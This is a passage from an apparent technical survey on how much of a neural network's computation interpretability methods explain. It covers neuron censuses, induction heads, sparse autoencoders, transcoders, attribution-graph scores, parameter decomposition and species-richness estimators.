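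For the same reason, one can't directly compare the 76.9% for copy suppression with the 89% for induction. They were calculated with different metrics, baselines and samples of text. If papers published the losses alongside the percentage, readers could recalculate it with another baseline.

### Inspecting every neuron or head

Researchers have studied only a handful of components in this much detail. They have also taken censuses of every component in part of a model, but with much less evidence about each one.

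In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier, into families such as detectors for edges, curves and fur. They judged each neuron by the images that activated it, by synthetic images designed to activate it, and by its connections to neighbouring layers. Some neurons were the subject of separate articles, but the researchers spent only a few minutes on many others.

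According to the newsletter *Dynamically Typed*, 85% of the neurons in the first layer detect either lines or contrasting colours. The fifth layer was harder to sort into families. Olah and colleagues found many neurons there that had no simple description, including some that seemed to be a step towards detecting animal body parts but also responded to much else. They warned that some of the families were merely convenient categories. Sorting neurons this way also describes what each one responds to without measuring how much of its effect on the classifier that response accounts for.

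A neuron that nobody could categorise may still be a mixture of features that people can describe. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. One neuron that Olah and colleagues could not categorise split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. Gorton also found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron covered, even though curve detectors were probably the best-studied neurons in the network. The 2020 census had therefore missed some features because it counted neurons. Gorton presents these as examples from very early work and doesn't estimate how many of the uncategorised neurons would split this way.

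*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) is the equivalent study for attention heads and covers all 144 in GPT-2 small. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, estimated how much each head contributed to each feature, and inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head. Heads in the first four layers mostly responded to single tokens and word pairs, and those in the middle layers to more abstract grammar and meaning.

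Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Ten features can show that a head has more than one role but not list all its roles, so a head that appeared to have one role might have had others further down the ranking. If the estimate is right, L10H7 is unusual in having one main role. This let McDougall and colleagues explain so much of it with one description, and the same approach would probably explain less of a typical head.

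Kissane and colleagues estimated how many features people could understand by inspecting 30 random features per layer. They looked at text that activated each feature strongly or weakly and at the words it promoted, and judged 80% interpretable on average. The lowest figure was 60%, in layer 8, but with only 30 features the true share there could easily be anywhere from 42% to 75%. This inspection was also much easier to pass than the test they gave a feature in another model that responds when "board" is about to repeat. For that feature, they compared its activity with a simple rule over a million tokens and checked all 68 cases where the rule applied but the feature did not activate. In each case, "board" would have been a poor prediction. The 80% is also a share of features, so it doesn't account for whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

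Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the human judge with a model. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 MLP neurons. GPT-4 was given passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of when the neuron was active. It then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real values.

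The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary of the work. A low score could mean that the neuron has no short description, or that GPT-4 failed to find one or apply it. GPT-4's limitations explain at least some of the low scores, since human explanations scored higher and stronger models wrote better explanations than weaker ones. Asking GPT-4 to look for counterexamples and revise its explanation also raised scores. Scores improved when the researchers changed the activation function of the network they were explaining, so they also depended on the network's design.

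Those scores date from 2023, and today's models might well write better explanations of the same neurons. But even a perfect score would only mean that the explanation predicts when a neuron is active. It wouldn't show how the neuron affects the output, which is the half of L10H7's job that "lowers the logit" describes. A survey based on these scores therefore measures something narrower than component coverage.

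### Induction heads and function vectors

A component that is easy to describe can also get credit for work that other components do. Induction heads are an example. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed them as the main source of in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The paper measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In small models, this difference grew at the point in training when induction heads appeared, and it shrank when the researchers ablated them.

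The 2022 paper noted that this measure can mislead, since ablating most of the other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. For example, a model might have a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If an ablation raises these losses to 3.5 and 2.9, the difference grows to 0.6, although the model is now worse at both positions. The extra context helps more because the model has become worse at predicting without it.

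People also often use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples, such as the rule for labelling sentences "foo" or "bar". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads are responsible for this ability. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that researchers can insert into a run on another prompt.

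They gave every attention head an induction score and a function-vector score. To measure the induction score, they used a repeated sequence of random tokens. The score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token that followed the current one last time. For the function-vector score, they averaged a head's output over normal prompts for a task, then inserted the average into prompts whose example answers had been shuffled. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

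In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads still scored high on induction, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, so ablating more and more of the top induction heads eventually removes function-vector heads as well.

Ablating induction heads initially reduced accuracy on the example-based tasks more than ablating random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads did. In the reverse experiment, ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered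 about equally. Earlier researchers had concentrated on small models because they are easier to analyse, and this made induction heads look more important than they are in larger models.

The 2022 result mostly holds for its original measure, the difference between loss on early and late tokens in the context. In models with at least 345 million parameters, this difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap was smaller in larger models. The mistake was to equate this difference with the ability to learn a task from examples.

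Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on right answers in example-based tasks, but chose induction heads for their attention to random tokens. A test of example-based tasks is therefore likely to favor the function-vector heads. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Neither of the later ablations removes the few heads that rank in the top 2% on both scores, so the experiment can't assign their contribution to either mechanism. Induction heads may also matter in ways that ablating a finished model can't reveal. Many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, while none changed in the other direction, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction makes the later mechanism easier to learn.

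Even so, the revision lowers the share of example-based learning that researchers can explain in detail. "Find the last occurrence of this token and copy what came next" is nearly a complete algorithm, whereas "carry a representation of the task" does not specify how the head computes that representation from the examples or how later components use it.

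## How much of a model do learned replacements and decompositions capture?

Explaining attention heads one at a time is slow, and most heads do several jobs. Researchers can instead train a second network to imitate large parts of the original model in a form that people can read, and then study the imitation. They train this replacement model on ordinary text rather than on a hand-picked task, which avoids one source of selection bias. They can also measure where the replacement differs from the original to estimate how much remains unexplained.

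### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Because networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons (superposition), a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes a vector of activations x from one place in the model, computes a longer vector z, and uses z to rebuild x:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z is a feature, and the function f sets most entries to zero. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) says that z is often at least 32 times as long as x. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping few features active on each token. People then label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

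A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can then replace a chain of similar features that pass the same information from layer to layer.

None of these imitations is exact. If y is the true output, ŷ the reconstruction and ȳ the average output, the share of variance left unexplained is

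E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

This is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that does no better than always predicting the average.

### Building a graph for one prompt

Researchers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model produces a single token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained them on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then the company's lightweight production model. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph as follows:

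1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and the features active at each token.
2. At each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the real MLP output. The difference becomes an error node.
3. Combine the features, error nodes, attention patterns and scaling factors into a "local" replacement model. On this prompt its output is identical to the original's, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss.
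4. Work backwards from the predicted token. With the recorded quantities held fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution becomes an edge.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, then label the remaining features and group those with related meanings.

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". In each path, features for the word promote features for writing its first letter in the right place, and those letter features promote "DAG".

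An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards ends there. The node adds the right vector to the computation, but nobody can say what the vector represents or what produced it.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Because the error nodes make the output match exactly, comparing outputs can't show how good a graph is. Ameisen and colleagues instead measured how much influence comes from error nodes. They took the absolute value of every edge and rescaled each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

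B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output entirely through features. It defines the completeness score as the share of nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

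Consider a graph with two features, F and G. Each row of the table shows where a node's input comes from.

| Node | Prompt tokens | F | G | Error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80% | – | – | 20% |
| G | 10% | 60% | – | 30% |
| Output | – | 20% | 60% | 20% |

G's influence on the output is 0.6. F's is 0.2 directly plus 0.6 × 0.6 through G, or 0.56. The prompt's tokens reach the output through F (0.56 × 0.8) and through G (0.6 × 0.1), so the replacement score is 0.51. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the features have weights of 0.6 and 0.56:

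completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.56 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.56) = 0.77

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because a step counts as explained even if the step before it isn't. The gap between the scores grows with the length of the chain. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.51 after three steps and 0.33 after five.

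This probably explains the results Ameisen and colleagues report for one prompt. A cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, scored 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

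Because the calculation uses absolute values, it can understate how much errors matter. Suppose features contribute +5 and −4 to an answer and an error node contributes +1. Features then account for 90% of the influence, even though the error node supplies half of the net effect of 2.

Graphs small enough for people to read also cover less than the full graph. On one acronym prompt, with removed nodes counted as errors, completeness was 0.87 for a graph pruned to 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default), and 0.58 with 27. The published diagrams are simpler still and often omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies both scores to the groups of features in its simplified graphs, so anything outside a group counts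 as unexplained. This is closer to what people usually mean by understanding a share of the computation.

### Half of the tokens and a quarter of the prompts

A harder test runs the replacement model without error nodes, so that a mistake in one layer affects the next. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced the MLP blocks, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. This transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

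Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the graphs to study Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate makes their case studies much easier to interpret, but it doesn't mean that they explained a quarter of the model's behaviour, because they chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying. They also say that the rate is hard to quantify. They warn that even the successful studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the examples are "undoubtedly a biased sample" because of the limits of their tools.

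In one of those studies, on rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes activates features for the word a second line will end on before writing that line, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned with something the transcoder had no feature for. The graphs can't distinguish these possibilities, so they are much stronger evidence that Haiku sometimes plans than that it sometimes doesn't.

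Later in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reported that they had reproduced many of the findings in smaller open models. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas first activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". But they also report that there were often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

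### What the graphs hold fixed

An attribution graph traces the information that each attention head moves from earlier tokens, but takes as given which tokens the head attends to.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem using the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph links this to the earlier "Sally". The graph does not show why the model attended to that word. Presumably, an induction head matched the two uses of "Aunt".

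The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. According to the graph, Haiku answered "B" because of features active on the text after "(B)", but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right option. The researchers searched by hand and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features affect the model's answer.

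Neither score reflects this omission, because both count information that passes through a fixed attention pattern as explained. A graph for "Sally" could score 1.0 on both and still omit the most interesting part of the mechanism.

In principle, researchers can trace attention patterns too. How strongly one token attends to another depends on pairs of features, one at each token, and each pair can be scored separately. With 100 features at each token, that is 10,000 pairs for a single head. The *circuit-tracer* paper, by Hanna and colleagues, cites 2025 work by Kamath and colleagues that addresses the gap in explaining attention by adding sparse autoencoders for attention layers or the residual stream. When the replications came out, nobody had reproduced such an extension on open models. Much of the work in 2026 has instead improved the transcoders, which reduces the error nodes but doesn't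 explain attention.

Graphs also show only active features, so they omit features whose inactivity helps explain an answer. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why the declining features were inactive. Comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" revealed those features.

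Finally, a replacement model can produce the right activations by a different mechanism. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the original model and in the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. On 20 prompts, a feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it in the original model. So the graphs are a decent guide to which features influence each other, but a high replacement score doesn't guarantee that the original model uses any particular path.

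### Why the remainder has no single size

Researchers sometimes call whatever the features miss "dark matter". They report at least three different quantities for it: the variance that the features leave unexplained, the loss of prediction quality when the features replace the original parts, and the influence that comes from error nodes.

The share of variance a replacement explains can differ greatly from how well it preserves the model's predictions. Suppose an MLP block's output has two independent parts, one with a variance of 99 that no later component uses, and one with a variance of 1 that determines the next word. A transcoder that reproduces only the first part explains 99% of the variance but gets the word wrong, while one that reproduces only the second explains 1% and gets it right.

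The published figures also differ. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The table compares these results with Anthropic's figures for the 18-layer model and with an experiment from the 2025 replications.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness | Match with the original's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
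| 18-layer model | 11.5% | 0.61 (one prompt) | 0.80 (one prompt) | Same top token on 50% of selected prompts |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, *CLT-Forge* | 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | – |
| GPT-2, before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.723 | – | KL divergence of 0.33 |
| GPT-2, after fine-tuning | 23% | 0.705 | – | KL divergence of 0.20 |

The transcoders in *CLT-Forge* leave roughly 5%, 20% or 25% uncaptured, depending on the measure. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, prompts and numbers of active features differ.

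The last two rows are more informative because they describe the same transcoders before and after further training, which was meant to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's more closely. The match improved by more than a third, but the reconstruction error hardly changed and the replacement score fell slightly, so whether the dark matter shrank depends on the measure used.

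The replications by Lindsey and colleagues also tested transcoders with an extra linear connection from the block's input to its output. This reduced the reconstruction error, but in GPT-2 it generally didn't improve the replacement score. The connection carries earlier errors forward along with everything else, and all of this can lower the reconstruction error, but the replacement score counts only what came from features.

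Some of the unexplained remainder may also reflect the tool more than the network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that share one dimension. If each is rarely active, a decoder that sets negative values to zero can recover both almost perfectly, but any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

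### Where the remainder is

The evidence so far suggests that the unexplained quarter of the variance doesn't resemble the rest, so leaving it out matters more than if it did.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. With ten active features in every layer, the unexplained variance was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15–19, and under 4% in the last layer. They then fixed only the total, at 360 features per token, so that the split among layers was learned during training. Most of layers 10–22 got 12–14 features each. The unexplained variance fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in layers 15–19 but rose in the last nine layers, so redistributing the same number of features reduced the overall figure only from 27.6% to 27.1%.

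Ameisen and colleagues found that features in the middle layers are the hardest to label. Features near the start often respond to particular words, and features near the end often make particular output words more likely. The most abstract features are in between, where the reconstruction in Qwen3-8B was worst. If other models are similar, transcoders capture how a model processes input words and produces output words better than they capture what it computes in the middle layers.

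Unusual inputs are another weak point. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, but the researchers couldn't trace why because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Prompts like this matter when auditing a model for dangerous behaviour, so averages over ordinary text are a poor guide for such audits.

Training for sparsity also affects what the features look like. There is evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition don't recover this structure and instead contain many separate features for combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. The replication team says transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in this way. The small number of active features in these descriptions follows from the training constraint, just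 as a small circuit follows from a high search threshold.

### Features that people have to understand

A feature counts as explained in both scores even if nobody knows what it does or its label is wrong, whereas an error node is visibly unexplained.

Addition is a useful check on feature labels, because researchers can run every two-digit sum and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given from example texts alone. They had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels in vaguer areas, such as refusals, to be worse. Shi and colleagues' survey reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score is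 weak evidence that the features are the network's own.

A larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error but leaves more features to understand, and they tend to be narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Reading through the 30 million features in Haiku's dictionary at a minute each would take a person 57 years without a break.

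A graph that uses all of the network's own neurons has no error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the full set of MLP neurons a replacement score of 1.0. However, such a graph is no easier to understand than the original network.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition also aims to leave nothing out, but it divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. If θ is the list of all the weights, the method looks for parts that satisfy

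θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The condition that the parts add up to the network's weights is easy to meet on its own. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, for example, is the sum of a million matrices that each contain one of its entries and zeros elsewhere. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, points out that parts can meet this condition and still be unrelated to the network's mechanisms. The method therefore adds two conditions. The network should need only a few parts on any one input, and each part should be simple, meaning that it involves few weight matrices and has low rank in each.

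Training works towards all three goals at once. For each input, the method estimates how much every part contributes, keeps the top few, and runs the network with only those. It then adjusts the parts so that the reduced network gives the same output as the original, while penalising complicated parts and any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights. (The researchers call the last condition "faithfulness", which has a different meaning in circuit research.)

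Storing many parts that are each as large as the network takes a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same three goals but uses rank-one pieces of single matrices, which take less memory. It also replaces the fixed number of active parts with a learned estimate of how important each piece is on each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applies this method to small transformers.

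Rank-one pieces are fairly easy to interpret. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece as a vector v, which determines what it reads, and a vector u, which determines what it writes. If gₖ is the importance of piece k, the output for an input x is approximately

ŷ = Σ gₖ (vₖ · x) uₖ

If every gₖ is 1 and the pieces add up to the matrix, this is the matrix's exact output. But the explanation of a single input uses only the important pieces, so it leaves a remainder even when the decomposition of the weights has none. Suppose four pieces contribute 5, 3, 0.4 and −0.2 to some output. The full sum is 8.2, and an explanation that keeps only the first two gives 8, which is off by 0.2.

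Still, this remainder is easier to study than an error node. It consists of pieces of the network's own weights, so researchers can trace what activates them, remove them, or look for them on other inputs. The method can also split the matrices that determine attention patterns, which MLP transcoders do not cover.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to language models. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, then clusters them into larger parts that may span several matrices. The number of parts depends partly on the clustering, so a claim to understand half of them could mean different things for the same weights.

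Even with an agreed list of parts, counting how many researchers understand can be misleading. Suppose a network consists entirely of 1,000 parts. Researchers understand 900 of them, each of which the network uses on one input in 10,000, but not the other 100, which it uses on every input. They have explained 90% of the parts, but on each input the network uses 100 parts they don't understand and, on average, 0.09 parts they do. Weighting each part by how often the network uses it, and by how much the output changes without it, would give a figure much closer to model coverage.

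## How can coverage be estimated for behaviours nobody chose?

Researchers could estimate model coverage by randomly sampling a model's predictions on ordinary text, trying to explain each one, and reporting the share they explained. Unlike weighting a network's parts by use, this doesn't require a list of parts or a way to tell which ones people understand.

### Sampling predictions at random

If researchers draw 100 predictions and explain 25, the estimate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 34%. If they explain 250 of 1,000, the interval narrows to 22% to 28%. Its width does not depend on the size of the model, so a sample of 100 is as informative about a very large model as about GPT-2 small. The predictions should come from different documents, because neighbouring tokens often depend on the same mechanism.

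The meaning of the percentage depends on which explanations researchers allow. If they test only the circuits they already have, it measures how much of the model's behaviour those circuits cover, which is presumably close to zero for any current language model. If they instead search for a new explanation of every prediction, it measures how often their method works. The finding that attribution graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts also measures how often a method works, but the researchers chose those prompts themselves.

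Before they draw the sample, researchers also have to decide what counts as explained, which means fixing the ablation method, the largest acceptable circuit, how closely its output must match the model's, and how long to spend on each prediction. They should count abandoned attempts as failures. These decisions can change the estimate more than sampling error does. If ten of the 75 failures are borderline, counting them as successes raises the estimate from 25% to 35%, which is outside the original interval.

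The coverage estimate also depends on how predictions are weighted, because some tokens are much easier to predict than others. Suppose circuits explain 60 of 100 predictions, and the model does better than a guess based on word frequencies by 1 nat on each of those 60 and by 5 nats on each of the other 40. The circuits then explain 60% of the predictions but only 23% of the improvement (60 of 260 nats).

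Oskin's search for small sufficient sets comes close to this design, although it covers only confident predictions. It has a fixed criterion for success, which it met on 60 of 150 sampled predictions in Llama-3.2 1B (40%, with an interval of 33–48%), 32 of 60 in Qwen2.5 7B (53%) and 134 of 150 in Gemma-3 1B (89%). Oskin attributes the failures to the search procedure, so a better search might raise these rates. A success shows only that a small set exists, not that anyone understands it, but reporting the failures makes the successes much easier to interpret. Oskin also selected the paper's example circuits mechanically, two per model, so they aren't just the tidiest ones.

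Random sampling is poor at finding rare behaviours. If a model does something on one token in a million, a sample of 1,000 predictions has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Researchers can draw extra predictions from contexts that worry them, then give those predictions less weight in the overall estimate, but this only helps if they know which contexts to worry about.

### Grouping predictions automatically

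Explaining each prediction separately is slow, and one circuit may account for many of them. In 2023, Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed a way to discover a model's behaviours by clustering, which groups predictions according to what happens inside the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied variants of this method to Pythia-70M:

1. They collected tokens that the model predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3 nats, depending on the experiment. This means the model gave the right token a probability of at least 90% or 74%.
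2. For each token, they recorded a vector describing the model's internal state. Some versions used activations, others the estimated effects of components, and another the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. If similar changes to the weights would improve two predictions, the model probably uses the same weights for both.
3. They grouped tokens with similar vectors.
4. For each group, they estimated the effect of setting each sparse autoencoder feature to zero, and kept the features with large effects.

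Setting features to zero avoids the need for a corrupted prompt, so the method works on text that wasn't written for an experiment. It produced thousands of circuits for behaviours that nobody had picked by hand.

Marks and colleagues examined some of these groups more closely. One contained predictions that continue a numbered sequence, and another contained predictions of "to" before a verb. Each looked like a single behaviour, but its circuit combined several mechanisms. For "to", one mechanism responds to words that can come directly before it, as in "They were excited to". The other responds to an object between a verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". A high faithfulness score wouldn't have revealed this, since Rai and colleagues found that one circuit can score well on two unrelated tasks.

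The count of "thousands of circuits" doesn't measure coverage, and Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these groups and circuits as an open problem. Their results on subject-verb agreement, a task they chose, show why evaluation matters. On average across four sentence structures, fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance, but the 86-node circuit they labelled for one of those structures had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

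If researchers did evaluate the groups, they could combine the results:

model coverage = Σ pₖ cₖ

Here pₖ is the share of all predictions that belong to group k, and cₖ is the share of the model's behaviour in that group explained by the group's circuit. Predictions outside every group count as unexplained. Suppose the filter in step 1 keeps 30% of tokens, 60% of those are in groups with working circuits, and the circuits explain 70% of the behaviour in their groups. Model coverage is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 13%.

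### What clustering leaves out

The filter excludes every prediction that the model got wrong or was unsure about, even though ordinary text often has several reasonable continuations. Marks and colleagues also removed tokens that would complete a pair already present in the text, because a model can predict these by induction. This makes sense for finding new behaviours, but it means the remaining tokens aren't a random sample of what the model does. (Features that recognise repetition turned up anyway. In a list of chapter headings, for example, they help the model get from "Chapter 3" to "Chapter 4".)

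Clustering also needs a behaviour to occur more than once in the sample. Most versions used 8,192 tokens, which gives a behaviour that occurs on one in 10,000 eligible tokens about a 20% chance of appearing at least twice. The version based on weight gradients used 100,000 tokens, where the same behaviour would appear about ten times.

Even for common behaviours, the groups depend on how researchers measure similarity. Two passages about cricket may produce similar activations even if the model uses different mechanisms to predict the next word in each. Researchers also choose the number of groups. In most versions, Marks and colleagues chose the number that gave the most groups containing more than one context, so it doesn't estimate how many behaviours the model has.

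### Estimating what hasn't turned up

Ecologists have a similar problem when they trap animals for a few weeks and want to know how many species they missed. Statisticians have developed estimators for this based on the species seen only once or twice. Researchers can apply the same arithmetic to the components that appear in circuits, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose researchers find circuits for a random sample of predictions and record each component every time it appears. They record n = 1,000 appearances of D = 550 distinct components. Of these components, f₁ = 400 appear once and f₂ = 100 appear twice. The Good-Turing estimate of coverage is

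1 − f₁ / n = 1 − 400 / 1,000 = 60%

This estimates the chance that the next appearance will be of a component already on the list. Deleting one appearance from the record shows why. Its component disappears from the list only if it appeared once, which is true of 400 of the 1,000 appearances. So about 40% of new appearances should be of components not yet on the list.

The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound on the total number of components, including those not yet seen:

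D + f₁² / (2f₂) = 550 + 160,000 / 200 = 1,350

If many components appear once and few appear twice, many others have probably not appeared at all. Suppose there are N components, all equally common, with an average of λ appearances each. The expected number with no appearances is Ne^(−λ), the number with one is f₁ = Nλe^(−λ), and the number with two is f₂ = Nλ²e^(−λ)/2. Substituting these values into f₁² / (2f₂) gives Ne^(−λ), the expected number unseen. When some components are rarer than others, the number unseen is larger than the formula gives, which is why Chao1 is a lower bound.

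In this example, the list contains at most an estimated 41% of the components (550 of 1,350) but accounts for 60% of appearances, because the missing components are rare. The first figure matters more for finding a hidden mechanism, and the second for estimating model coverage.

### How often components recur

Oskin's results let us compare this example with real circuits. In eleven models from other developers, 71% to 82% of the distinct components in the circuits produced by Oskin's disputed counting rule appeared in only one prediction. In the smaller sufficient sets, the share was 79% to 100%.

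These percentages don't determine the Good-Turing estimate, which also depends on how often the other components appear. If 75% of components appear once and the rest appear twice each, estimated coverage is 40%. If the rest appear 20 times each, it is 87%. If every component appears once, the estimate is zero, and Chao1 requires division by zero because no component has appeared twice.

Oskin concludes that a small shared set of components recurs across predictions, while the rest do not. A larger count in the same paper suggests that the lack of recurrence is partly due to small samples. Across 1.5 million predictions in the model with GPT-2 small's architecture, 85.9% of the 46,080 components appeared in at least one circuit, and 57.2% appeared at least 20 times. Many components that appear only once in a sample of a hundred predictions would probably appear again in a larger sample.

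The estimators also make assumptions that don't hold for these circuits:

- *Appearances should be independent.* Components appear in sets, so 1,000 appearances might come from only 20 predictions with 50 components each. The uncertainty is then closer to that of a sample of 20. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole predictions instead of single appearances.
- *A search should identify the same components each time.* Oskin's searches from different starting points found sets with a Jaccard index of only 0.31 for the same prediction. Some components therefore look rare because the search happened to choose another set that worked. This lowers the Good-Turing estimate and raises Chao1, which may then no longer be a lower bound.
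- *The sample should represent the population.* Oskin used only confident predictions, and the sufficient sets come only from predictions where the search succeeded. An estimate from these circuits wouldn't apply to the rest of the model's behaviour.

Chao1 would be more useful for estimating the number of mechanisms in a network than the number of components, which researchers already know. But they would first need a rule for deciding when two circuits count as the same mechanism. A strict rule would treat almost every circuit as new, while a loose one would make coverage look high.

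### An estimate for the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have tried to estimate how much of a brain area they understand. In 2005, Bruno Olshausen and David Field did this for V1, the first area of the cortex that processes visual input. They argued that researchers had studied a biased sample of its neurons, because electrodes pick up large and active neurons most easily. Their rough estimate was that researchers had characterised about 40% of the population, and that models explained 30–40% of the variance in those neurons' responses. Multiplying the two shares gives

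0.4 × 0.3 = 12% to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

The calculation counts neurons that nobody has characterised as zero. Quoting only the 30–40% would be like treating the faithfulness of published circuits as the share of the whole model that has been explained. The product is still crude, because it treats all neurons as equally important and equates variance explained with understanding.

Researchers can record every component of an artificial network on every input, but they still choose which components to explain. The copy suppression account explains 76.9% of the direct effect of one attention head in GPT-2 small. If all 144 heads count equally, that adds about 0.5 percentage points to the share explained across the whole model's heads. Researchers could estimate this overall share by picking 20 heads at random, spending the same time on each, and averaging the shares they explain. Heads they couldn't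 explain would count as low scores instead of going unreported.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

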